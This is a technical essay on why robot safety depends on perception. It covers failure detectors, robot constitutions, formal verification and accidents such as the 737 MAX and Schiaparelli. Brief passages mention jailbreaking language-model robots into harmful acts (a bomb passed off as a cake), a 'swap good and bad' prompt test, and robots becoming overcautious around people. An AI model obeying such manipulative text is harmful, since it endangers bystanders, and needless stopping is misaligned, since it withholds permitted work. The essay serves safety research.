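A detector's alarms can look more reliable in tests than in real use because robots fail more often in tests. If half of the 1,000 rollouts had failed, the same detector would have caught 390 failures and raised 110 false alarms, so 78 percent of its alarms would have been real. At a failure rate of 5 percent, about five in six alarms would be false, and staff may start to ignore them. For half the alarms to be real at that failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 22 percent to about 4 percent.

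### Alarms in unfamiliar conditions

A conformal threshold assumes that new rollouts resemble those used to set it. In a hospital, this assumption fails whenever changes in the lighting, the furniture or the staff's wording affect the scores. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare SAFE for such a distribution shift. They added clutter and unfamiliar objects to scenes, reworded instructions, ran the VLA again, and used the new rollouts for both training and setting the threshold.

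They report F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are real, with recall *R*, the share of failures caught:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For π0 on a physical robot, SAFE had an F1 score of 0.41 and SAFECAST 0.54, but a rule that always predicts failure scored 0.73. Because that rule flags every rollout, its recall is 1 and its precision equals the failure rate. A score of 0.73 implies that about 58 percent of the rollouts failed. F1 doesn't count successful rollouts that are correctly left unflagged, so this useless rule scores well when failures are common.

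The detectors' scores are averages over nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, so a single well-chosen threshold might do better. SAFECAST beat the rule in the other three comparisons, by 0.81 to 0.77 for another VLA on the physical robot and by wider margins for π0 in simulation. Still, its result for π0 on the physical robot is poor for a detector designed to cope with changed conditions.

The paper's other measure, ROC-AUC, differs from the usual AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. The researchers calculated the false-alarm rate and the share of failures caught at each of the nine values of α, then measured the area under the line through those points. If the false-alarm rates ran from 0.1 to 0.9, a perfect detector would score 0.8 and a random one 0.4. With a narrower range, both would score lower. The rule that always predicts failure produces a single point, so it scores 0.

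On this scale, SAFECAST scored 0.38 and SAFE scored 0.26 for π0 on the physical robot. These scores do not mean that either method was worse than guessing. A wider range of false-alarm rates also raises the score, so SAFECAST's higher score does not necessarily mean that it separated failures from successes better.

This kind of preparation helps with changes that people anticipated and included. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary changes, and that performance may still fall when a robot encounters a change outside their set.

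### World models that estimate their own errors

A learned world model can also estimate how reliable its own forecast is. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, trained a video model to estimate the probability that the error in each small part of a predicted image is below a chosen limit.

One version of their training penalises each confidence *q* by $(q-y)^2$, where *y* is 1 if the prediction turned out accurate and 0 if it didn't. If predictions of a certain kind are accurate with probability *p*, the average penalty is

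$$p\,(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2$$

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. For predictions that are right 80 percent of the time, a confidence of 0.8 costs 0.16 on average and a confidence of 1 costs 0.20. Training therefore discourages overconfidence, at least on the kind of data it uses.

On recordings of robot arms, lower confidence went with larger errors, and the model could show low-confidence areas on a coloured map. In experiments with a physical arm, it also detected surroundings and actions unlike those in its training data. *ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to another world model. Low-confidence areas generally coincided with errors around arms, handled objects, points of contact and places where one object hid another. The paper used the maps to select further training data, not to stop a robot.

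The network that Chen and colleagues used to reduce rewards for unreliable imagined sequences serves a similar purpose during training. Its training targets are averages of four scores. Three compare predicted and actual video on visual features, depth and motion, and the fourth rates image quality. They call this average a proxy that can't guarantee physical validity, and note that "task failure alone does not imply hallucination". For example, a world model may be correct when it predicts that a cup will fall and the task will fail.

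All these estimates concern the difference between predicted and recorded images. A world model can predict the image of a linen trolley confidently and accurately while holding no information about the nurse behind it.

### Task failure, physical hazards and false beliefs

Most of the detectors above learn from whether the robot completed its task. Suppose the delivery robot drives past the hidden nurse at full speed and delivers the medicines on time. The developers label the rollout a success and may train the detector on it as an example of normal operation. They may also use it to set the conformal threshold, which makes an alarm less likely the next time the robot does the same thing.

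If a robot is wrong about where someone is in 40 of 1,000 deliveries, and only two of those 40 fail, the other 38 count as successes. A detector that predicted task failure perfectly would raise no alarm in any of those 38.

A robot can also fail without holding a false belief. The *GreenWAM* network, for example, correctly predicted its own failures but carried out the actions anyway. An alarm would be useful in such a case, but it would indicate a bad choice of action rather than a false belief.

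Success can hide a robot's reliance on memory. When Zhang, Li and colleagues blocked π0.5's direct route from instruction to movement in the original scenes, the arm still reached the target in 199 of 200 attempts. Another route also led the arm to the target, so success in those scenes could not show which route the robot normally followed. The difference appeared only when the researchers moved the target.

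*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 30 November 2026) describes a newer system that looks for physical hazards instead of failed tasks. The robot generates an image of the likely outcome before each short series of movements. A separate network scores the risk, and the robot backs away if the score is too high. To train that network, the researchers executed altered movements, mostly in simulation, and labelled about 25,000 short sequences by outcome, such as a collision, a dropped object or a knife touching a hand.

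The network reached a balanced accuracy of 92.1 percent on sequences it was not trained on. In new scenes of familiar tasks, it reduced the share of attempts with a hazardous event from 27.0 to 10.8 percent without lowering task success. On a physical arm with staged hazards, the number of such attempts fell from 43 to 6 out of 60. These results are better than those of most of the failure detectors, but they measure something different and cover much shorter periods than a whole household task.

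The risk network would count a collision as hazardous even if the robot went on to complete its task. But its score depends on the robot's own cameras and forecast, so it could miss a person who appears in neither. Its training labels also generally treat a near miss as safe, even if the delivery robot passes within a few centimetres of the nurse.

To measure how well a robot detects false beliefs, testers would need to know both the actual state of the world and what the robot's model contains. In a simulator, they could place a person behind the trolley, confirm that the robot's object list has no entry for that person, and count how often an alarm goes off before the robot passes the trolley, whether or not it completes the delivery. With a VLA, they would first need a way to find out what the network represents, and then to check that the representation influences the robot's movements.

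## What safety rules and safety proofs assume about perception

A hospital might give its delivery robot the rule "drive no faster than 0.3 metres per second within two metres of a person". The rule is about people in the corridor, but the software can only look people up in its object list. At each step it finds the entries marked "person" and compares their stored distances with two metres. If *v* is the robot's speed, $\hat{L}$ the people on its list and $\hat{d}(o)$ the stored distance to entry *o*, the program checks

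$$v \le 0.3 \quad\text{or}\quad \hat{d}(o) > 2 \ \text{ for every } o \in \hat{L}$$

The hats mark the robot's estimates. The hospital wants the condition to hold for the true values and the people who are actually there. When the list is empty, the program has nothing to compare, so the condition is true at any speed. The robot can therefore drive past the nurse behind the linen trolley at full speed without ever breaking its rule.

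Rewriting the rule doesn't get round this. A stricter rule, or one in plain English, still takes its input from the robot's world model.

### What obedience depends on

Obeying the rule protects the nurse only if all of these hold:

- The robot detects the nurse. Without an entry in the list, the rule has nothing to apply to.
- It puts the nurse in the right category. An entry marked "trolley" triggers the rule about trolleys, if there is one.
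- It locates the nurse accurately and in time. Suppose the stored position is half a second old, the robot is driving at 1 m/s and the nurse is walking towards it at 1.4 m/s. A stored distance of 2 metres then means a real distance of 0.8 metres.
- The robot's action has the predicted effect. A command to slow down helps only if the wheels grip.

Suppose each condition holds in 99 percent of the encounters in which the conditions above it hold. All four then hold in $0.99^4$, or about 96 percent, of encounters. In the other 4 percent, the robot may obey its rule without giving the intended protection. Usually nobody gets hurt, because the nurse steps aside or the error is small. Perfecting the program that checks the rule would not reduce the 4 percent.

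Some rules require less from perception than others. Toyota's earlier Potaro stopped for anything in its path, so it did not need to classify objects. A rule against pointing a knife at somebody requires the robot to recognise the knife and the person, and to determine which way the blade is facing.

### Asimov's First Law

In Isaac Asimov's stories, the First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. Obeying this law requires far more perception than obeying the hospital's speed rule. The robot has to recognise everybody its movements might affect and foresee any injury. Because the law also covers inaction, the robot has to notice dangers it did not cause, such as a patient choking in a room it is driving past.

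Murphy and Woods doubted that robots could perceive all this infallibly, and they also objected to making the robot responsible for safety at all. Legally, a robot is a product, so after an accident people look for whoever set it up wrongly or failed to stop it. Murphy and Woods proposed a replacement rule that forbids people to deploy a robot unless the people and robots working together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.

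The four conditions still have to hold under the new law, but the law makes somebody who can test them responsible for them. A hospital can measure how many people a robot misses, which the robot cannot do itself, by placing staff behind trolleys, in wheelchairs and on the floor and counting how many appear in the object list. Murphy and Woods also wanted robots to carry recorders like an aircraft's black box. If the recorder stored the object list, an investigator could tell whether a robot broke its rule or followed it based on a false belief.

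In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) treats Asimov's stories as a thought experiment in engineering and finds that many of the difficulties in them arise because the robots are not omniscient. In one story, a murderer has one robot mix a poison into some milk and a second robot serve it to the victim, who dies. The second robot may have recognised the victim perfectly, but it did not know about the poison. Another robot brushes aside a man's threatening arm and breaks it. That robot could not know that the bone would break, so its false belief was about the effect of its own action.

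A safety rule can also fail because of how its categories are defined. Clarke points out that a maker could define "human" by height, skin colour or accent. A robot with such a definition could injure somebody who didn't fit it and still comply with the law.

In Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun*, a character angry about these gaps accuses roboticists of defrauding mankind by leaving words out of the First Law. With the missing words restored, the law only forbids a robot from doing things it knows would injure somebody and from knowingly failing to prevent harm.

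The longer wording describes what a program can enforce. It is also much easier to obey, because ignorance becomes an excuse. A robot with a cloth over its camera may not know of anyone nearby, and could then drive at any speed without breaking the rule. Under negligence law, people can be liable for harm because of what they should have noticed, as well as what they knew. Designers could give robots a similar duty, such as scanning a doorway before driving through it. That would prevent some accidents, but the robot would rely on its own belief about whether it had scanned the doorway, so it could count a frozen camera image as a scan.

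Clarke also argues that Asimov's robots would need another law forbidding a robot to act unless its actions are subject to the other laws. A controller would have to detect any potential breach, then report it or immobilise the robot. A controller that relied on the serving robot's own beliefs would have found nothing wrong with the milk.

### Constitutions for robots run by language models

In 2009 roboticists also said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a machine because nobody knew how to program a law written in English. Language models have removed that obstacle. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's work on robot constitutions, which are lists of rules in ordinary language that developers place at the start of a model's prompt. The model then judges whether an instruction would violate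 the rules.

AI models wrote most of the rules. Given an ordinary photograph of a home or office, a model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw, and an image generator edited the photograph accordingly. The model then wrote instructions for the altered scene and rules against following the harmful instructions. Other programs merged and amended the rules.

To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues compared the model's verdicts on instructions with people's. They repeated the test with a prompt that told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution. The percentages show how often the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with people:

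| Constitution | Normal prompt | "Swap good and bad" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.6 |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1 | 65.1 |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7 | 80.9 |

The best constitution, which has 128 rules and is about as long as a short novel, averages 84.3 percent over the two prompts. With a normal prompt, it scores only about four points higher than using no constitution. Part of that gain may come from the wording of the question, because the version without a constitution asked whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than asking whether it breaks a rule. The larger benefit is protection against a model whose own values are bad.

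These scores mostly measure how well a model judges a scene that has been described to it. In one example, the description includes a young child watching a recycling robot sort rubbish. The instruction is to ignore the child and crush the rubbish with the gripper. The model only has to recognize that this is a bad idea, whereas a real robot would also have to detect the child.

In a live trial over video, the model had to identify the objects itself. It correctly objected to using a knife on a hand, but it also objected to cutting a banana, which it had classed as a fragile item.

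Sermanet and colleagues say explicitly that a robot constitution depends on perception. Other researchers had talked language-model robots into harmful actions, in some cases using only text. For example, a robot might agree to deliver a cake that is really a bomb. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution can catch this without "a grounded and trusted signal". The problem is the same as in the poisoned milk example, and a camera would not necessarily help if the cake box were closed.

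A later version of the benchmark tests more of the steps between seeing a danger and preventing an injury. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave written accounts of dangerous situations, based on hospital injury reports, to the leading models of September 2025. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in 92.3 percent of cases on average. When the models had to recognise the risk in a short generated video, performance dropped by 40 percent for GPT-5, 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and a modest amount for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

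The models found it even harder to judge timing and predict the effects of actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury were off by about 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for a person to walk about a metre. The best models scored 74 percent on predicting how a proposed action would change the risk. In another test, models had to point to objects in a picture that a robot could handle within its stated limits, such as a maximum weight. Even the best model broke these limits in 38.6 percent of cases.

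Newer models are better, but it is still useful to distinguish knowing a rule from applying it to a scene. *HazardArena* (2026) tests this with pairs of scenes that require the same movements, only one of which is dangerous. A VLA that reacts to the danger should behave differently in the two. The paper reports that further training on safe examples alone made VLAs more skilful but no safer, and could increase the hazard.

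In some new systems, the robot's perception also determines which safety rules it follows. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes a robot that uses a vision-language model to derive rules from what its camera shows. The model might permit driving on the floor but not near a wet-floor sign. A perception system then locates the floor and the sign, and a controller keeps the robot within the permitted area. Engineers therefore don't have to write a rule for every hazard. But if the model overlooks the sign, it may not produce the rule about it, and the controller could let the robot drive onto the wet floor while correctly enforcing all the other rules.

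Recognising people can also make a robot overly cautious. *LEASH* (2026), which tests robots run by foundation models on 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, reports that this happened with some models around real people, but not in similar simulated scenes. A hospital could not learn from simulation alone how often such a robot would stop on a ward.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, plans a robot's tasks and hands the movements to a VLA. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether such a model refuses unsafe commands to the VLA and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help is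 sensible when the robot has recorded a doubt, but a robot that has missed a person has no doubt about them that would lead it to ask.

The model is less reliable at judging whether its actions are working. Given a video frame, it correctly identified which fifth of a task the robot had reached 57.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Competing models did worse. Even so, a robot that believes it has finished clearing a corridor may be well short of finishing.

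Google DeepMind doesn't offer these abilities as a safety system. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, it describes the function that stops a robot when people enter its working area as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### A minimum distance between cars

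Rules for self-driving cars are precise enough to show what a perception error costs in metres. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. One of them gives the minimum distance to the car in front. It assumes that the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The following car goes on accelerating until it reacts, and then brakes more gently. The distance has to be large enough that the cars still don't touch:

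$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, and *a* is the rear car's acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at $b_r$, and the front car brakes at $b_f$. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

Suppose the car's software believes that both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The reaction time is 0.5 s, the acceleration 2 m/s², the car's own braking 4 m/s² and the lead car's braking 8 m/s². Then

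$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40.4 \text{ m}$$

If the lead car is actually travelling at 15 m/s, it needs only 14.1 metres to stop instead of 25, and the required following distance rises to 51.3 metres. The software still calculates 40.4 metres. If the lead car then brakes hard and the following car behaves as the rule assumes, they collide at about 9.4 m/s (34 km/h), even though the software applied the rule correctly.

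Other errors have similar effects:

| What is actually true | Distance the rule asks for | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is as believed | 40.4 m | 40.4 m |
| The lead car travels at 15 m/s, not 20 | 40.4 m | 51.3 m |
| The following car travels at 21 m/s, not 20 | 40.4 m | 46.3 m |
| The following car can brake at only 3 m/s², not 4 | 40.4 m | 58.8 m |
| There is a lead car, but the software has not detected it | none | 40.4 m |

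In this example, overestimating the brakes is more harmful than misjudging the lead car's speed by a quarter. The speed error is also relatively easy to notice. The gap shrinks by five metres every second while the software predicts a constant gap, so a residual test should soon raise an alarm. An undetected car triggers no rule, and the software has no stored distance to compare with later readings.

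Another RSS rule covers some road users that the car can't see. It requires the car to be careful where its view is limited, for example because a child might run out from behind a parked van. A delivery robot with such a rule would slow down at the linen trolley even with no nurse on its list, but only if it recognised that the trolley blocked its view. The rule doesn't protect someone who is in plain sight of the sensors but whom the software has failed to detect.

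Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately from the driving rules. They distinguish a safety-critical miss, where the software takes a dangerous situation for a safe one, from a safety-critical ghost, where it takes a safe situation for a dangerous one and may brake for no reason. They want the chance of such mistakes to be about one in a billion. Showing this directly would take roughly a billion test examples, so they propose building three separate sensing systems and following the majority.

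For a miss to get through, at least two of the three systems must make it together. Let *p* be the chance that one system misses. If any two systems miss together with a probability of at most $c\,p^2$, then, since there are three pairs,

$$P(\text{majority misses}) \le 3\,c\,p^2$$

If the systems' errors are independent, *c* is 1. A miss rate of one in 100,000 per system then gives a bound of 3 in 10 billion, and the developers can test each system on roughly 100,000 examples.

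The saving depends on *c*. If two systems miss together 100 times as often as independence implies, the bound rises to 3 in 100 million, 30 times the target. Testing each system separately can't reveal this. Measuring such rare joint misses directly would take about as many examples as the method was meant to save. The developers can still argue that the systems fail for different reasons, as a camera and a radar often do.

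### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. The people who assessed the alarm decided against retaliation. International tension was low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York.

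In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a mathematical proof that the system's program was correct could not have prevented the alarm.

To build a computer system, Smith argued, designers first model the part of the world it will deal with. They then use the terms of that model to write a specification of what the system should do and a program for how to do it. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. It therefore relates two descriptions that rest on the same model. If the model omits the moon, the specification and the program will too, and the proof can still succeed. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

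Simulations have the same weakness, because their makers also work from a model. If nobody thought of the moon when designing the program, the simulator is unlikely to include it.

Smaller examples fit the four conditions for obedience. Some traffic lights detect waiting vehicles with metal detectors under the road, which may miss a bicycle because it contains too little metal. Smith also saw a tractor still in the middle of a junction when the other road got a green light, because the system's model assumed that vehicles cross faster. At Thule, the radar received a real echo, but the system misclassified it.

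The specification can also fail to express what somebody wanted. In another of his examples, a program is asked for two numbers whose product is 14, and it returns 1 and 14. Wiener illustrated this fault with the monkey's paw, and correcting the program's world model would not fix it.

Smith thought that people had the same limit, since all reasoning uses partial models. A person with only seconds to decide on a nuclear strike would worry him for much the same reason as a computer would. He recommended slowing the weapons systems down. At Thule, people had time to consider facts missing from the machine's model, such as Khrushchev's whereabouts.

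When he wrote, researchers could prove programs correct only if they were no longer than several hundred lines. Proofs now cover far larger programs, but this doesn't affect the argument, because even a proof of a delivery robot's entire software would start from assumptions about what its sensor readings mean.

### Verifying choices against beliefs

One response is to prove something about the robot's decisions without claiming anything about the world. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) separates the program that makes a robot's decisions from the controllers that carry them out. This program, called an agent, stores its beliefs and goals explicitly. A model checker, which checks every possible run of a program, then tests the agent against all the beliefs that perception might supply.

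For the delivery robot, the property to check might be

$$\Box\,\big(B(\text{person within 2 m}) \rightarrow \text{choose to slow down}\big)$$

The square means "always", and *B* means that the agent believes what follows in brackets. In one of the paper's examples, a robot searches an area for survivors. The researchers prove that if the robot decides it can leave, it believes either that it has found somebody or that the area is empty, but they don't try to prove that it never leaves a survivor behind.

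This is a modest claim, but the check is thorough. The model checker tries every combination of beliefs, whether true or false. It also tests the program that makes the decisions rather than a simplified description of it. If the robot passes and then speeds past a nurse, investigators can rule out that it believed somebody was close and decided not to slow down.

The number of cases to check grows quickly. An agent with ten yes-or-no beliefs can hold 1,024 combinations of them at each step, which gives more than a billion sequences over three steps. Engineers can exclude some of these cases, for example by assuming that perception never reports a door as both open and closed. Each exclusion makes the check faster but makes the result depend on another assumption about perception.

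The method also requires named beliefs, but a VLA has no explicit entry for "person within 2 m" to put into the formula. A proof that relied on a probe instead would be subject to the probe's limits.

### What a conditional guarantee is good for

The computer scientist Peter Ladkin thought Smith's conclusion was too sweeping. In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) agreed that a proof can't show that hardware will work, but pointed out that a specification can allow for hardware failure. Instead of "the system does *P*", an engineer can prove "the system does *P* or the hardware has failed". If the system then doesn't do *P*, the fault is in the hardware, and a hardware engineer should deal with it rather than the programmers. For systems with human operators, Ladkin proposed a similar specification, in which the system does what it should if the operator follows the specified procedure.

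The same can be done for perception. Let *A* be the statement that all four conditions for obedience hold, and let *P* be the statement that the robot keeps its speed rule for the people who are actually in the corridor. Suppose engineers have proved that *A* implies *P*. Every violation of *P* is then also a failure of *A*. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the probabilities that each condition fails in an encounter, it follows that

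$$P(\text{violation}) \le P(A \text{ fails}) \le p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4$$

Suppose tests show that the robot fails to detect a person in 10 of 10,000 encounters, chooses the wrong category in 2, gets the position badly wrong in 5, and fails to slow down as predicted in 1. The robot then breaks the rule in at most 18 of 10,000 encounters, even if the failures are related. Missed detections account for more than half of that total, so the hospital should spend money on better detection before it buys better brakes. Without the proof, the hospital would also have to consider the program that applies the rule as a possible cause.

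All four numbers come from tests, and they may not hold on a ward with different lighting or furniture. The proof that *A* implies *P* is also only about a model. If the engineers forgot that a runaway bed could push the robot from behind, the robot might exceed its speed limit beside a patient even with all four conditions satisfied. Smith's objection still applies to anything the engineers didn't think to include in *A*.

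Ladkin largely accepted this. He called requirements the weak point and knew of no similar way to protect against mistakes in them. He gave missile warning as a case where nobody may be able to establish precisely that a system does what its users intend. His counterexamples to Smith came mainly from mathematics. A program that calculates a greatest common divisor needs no model of its surroundings, so engineers can prove it correct down to the hardware.

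His most useful argument for robotics borrows from the philosopher George Berkeley. If designers had access only to their model and never to the world, they could not judge whether the model resembled anything. Since they evidently can judge this, at least in some respects, they must have some access to the world. An engineer can measure the corridor with a tape and find that the robot's lidar reads 10 centimetres too long, even if the robot cannot discover this from its own readings.

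Quartey (2026) tries to make more of a robot's assumptions available for inspection. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral dissertation made public in November, asks whether the robot understood the request, whether its actions had the intended effects, and whether its internal model of the world still matches reality. The last two questions cover the four conditions for obedience. The first matters because a robot that misunderstands an instruction can cause harm even when its perception is perfect.

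The dissertation presents a system for each question. LIMP translates a spoken or written request into explicit constraints, such as the order of steps or a place to avoid, and links the words to objects in the scene. A person can check that the robot has picked out the right red book before it moves. REALM keeps a three-dimensional model of the scene from one task to the next. When the robot plans to move an object, REALM predicts the change and updates that part of the model, so the next plan starts from the new arrangement. PACTS trains skills that produce movements and predict the facts those movements should make true, such as "the robot is holding the book".

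With these facts explicit, a planner can detect that a step has not had its expected effect and choose another. This would help the robot arm whose cup somebody took away, if the skill stopped reporting "holding the cup" once the camera showed an empty gripper. Quartey cautions that the reports are predictions, not independent measurements of success, although new observations keep updating them. REALM's predicted scene can also become the starting point for the next task, so a robot in a real building would have to reconcile the prediction with what it then observes. The dissertation's stated goal is robots whose behaviour people can assess "under the assumptions of their models".

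## Accidents in which a machine acted correctly on a false model

Most of the detailed evidence about machines acting on false models comes from crashes. If a delivery robot drives too fast past a nurse it has not detected and nobody gets hurt, probably no one will investigate. After a crash, investigators can compare the machine's recorded estimates with what was actually there, sometimes to a tenth of a second.

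Several of these machines were aircraft or spacecraft. They belong here because they work like robots. Sensors supply an estimate of the surroundings, a program applies a rule to it, and motors or thrusters carry out the result. Their models are also small. When the relevant part is a single angle or altitude, investigators can identify exactly which value was false and work out what the machine would have done with the true one. The cases are less informative about vision-language-action models, because nobody can read their estimates directly in this way.

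### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model it replaced, and Boeing's tests showed that they would change how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. This is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the wing stalls if the angle gets too large. Boeing added a program called MCAS to lower the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and it took the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors.

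Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. The Indonesian transport safety committee's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019) describes a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. At one point it showed 18 degrees while the right sensor showed −3. The flight-control system MCAS was using the left sensor, so its input indicated that the nose was dangerously high, although the aircraft was in no danger of stalling.

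Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down as designed. The captain raised it again with the trim switches on the control wheel. Five seconds later, because the reading was still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again. It did this more than 20 times in about five and a half minutes. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who did not trim enough to offset the next activation, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing everyone on board.

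The left and right sensors gave different readings from the take-off run onwards, more than two minutes before the first automatic nose-down movement. A warning about this should have appeared on the pilots' displays, but the delivered software showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator. About 20 percent of airlines had bought the indicator, and Lion Air was not one of them.

The pilots were best placed to notice the problem, but their manuals did not mention MCAS. The evening before, a different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft. They saw the stabiliser moving by itself, cut the power to its motor and flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. Their entry in the maintenance log did not mention the continuous stall warning or the procedure that had worked.

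On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed with 157 people on board, which brought the deaths to 346. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019) records that shortly after take-off the left sensor's value rose erroneously to about 75 degrees, while the right sensor showed about 15. These pilots also cut the power to the stabiliser motor. According to *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, the aircraft was by then flying so fast that they could not turn the hand wheel against the force of the air. They switched the power back on, and MCAS resumed.

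Investigators still disagree about how much the second crew could have done to prevent the crash. The Ethiopian final report named MCAS as the probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2023) objected that the report paid too little attention to human performance. Flightradar24 reports that the French investigators also published separate comments, which is unusual.

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. In the version that returned to service, MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, so a difference of 21 degrees would have disabled it before it acted.

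### Schiaparelli, 2016

The European Space Agency's test lander Schiaparelli reached Mars on 19 October 2016. According to *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the report by the agency's inspector general, the capsule swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure when the parachute opened. The sensor raised a flag, and while the flag was up, the software assumed that the capsule was turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, though it was really swinging back and forth. This made the estimated orientation wrong by about 165 degrees. The software calculated that the capsule was almost upside down, but by then it was hanging steadily under its parachute.

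The radar altimeter worked properly. It measured the distance *r* to the ground along the capsule's axis, and the software converted this into an altitude using the estimated angle θ between the axis and the vertical:

$$h = r\cos\theta$$

Altitude and distance are almost equal when θ is near zero. When θ is 165 degrees, its cosine is about −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 km becomes an altitude of −3.6 km.

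The software then followed its landing routine. The altitude was below the limit for releasing the parachute, so it released the parachute. It fired the thrusters and was to switch them off once the lander's energy fell below a threshold. For each kilogram, that energy is roughly

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + gh$$

where *g* is about 3.7 m/s² on Mars. An altitude of −3.6 km contributes about −13,000 joules. Even a speed of 150 m/s would add only 11,250, so the total was negative and the condition was met at once. The thrusters stopped after 3 seconds; ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned time as 30. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at roughly 150 m/s.

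For about 30 seconds before the parachute came off, the lander had data that contradicted its model. Its radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if it had been pointing at the sky, as the model implied. The software also compared the radar with the motion sensors, and this check failed for more than five seconds. But the engineers had assumed that any such disagreement would come from a radar error. Since landing without radar was impossible, the software kept using the radar data together with the false orientation. It had no check for a negative altitude.

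Nobody could have intervened during the landing, because radio signals take minutes to travel between Mars and Earth. The engineers had a better chance to prevent the failure before launch. Their simulations had produced rotation rates above 150 degrees per second, but nobody had measured how long the sensor's flag stayed up. They believed it was 15 milliseconds, and Tolker-Nielsen writes that the landing would probably have succeeded if that had been true. The inquiry is closed, and the follow-up lander covered by its recommendations has not yet flown.

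### ispace's first Moon lander, 2023

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lander on 26 April 2023. On the way to the landing site, the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground drops by about 3 km, and its altimeter reading rose sharply. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, confirms that the reading was correct.

The software had a filter that rejected any altimeter reading too far from its own estimate, in case the altimeter failed. According to ispace (2023), the software wrongly classified the altimeter as faulty and ignored its readings from then on. When the lander's estimated altitude reached zero, its actual altitude was about 5 km. It had slowed to less than 1 m/s, as a lander should just above the ground, and it kept descending at low speed until the fuel ran out and it fell.

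The altimeter readings contradicted the model. Flight controllers in Tokyo were receiving data, but everything appeared to match the plan up to the scheduled landing time. Here too, there was a better chance to catch the error earlier. The company changed the landing site after finishing its main design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new route.

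ispace's second lander crashed in June 2025. This time the company traced the loss to the laser altimeter itself, which had been late in delivering valid measurements.

### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a woman pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system was approaching at about 45 mph (20 m/s). According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched between the two several times. With 2.6 seconds left, it classified her as a bicycle, then as an unknown object, and finally as a bicycle again.

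Each time the software changed the object's category, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. If someone is 7 metres from the car's path and walking towards it at 1.4 m/s, a program can calculate from two successive positions that they will reach it in five seconds. It can't calculate a speed from only one position. Uber's software therefore predicted that the pedestrian would stay where she was or, once the category had been stable for a moment, travel along the next lane as traffic does. Both predictions put her outside the car's path, so the car kept its speed.

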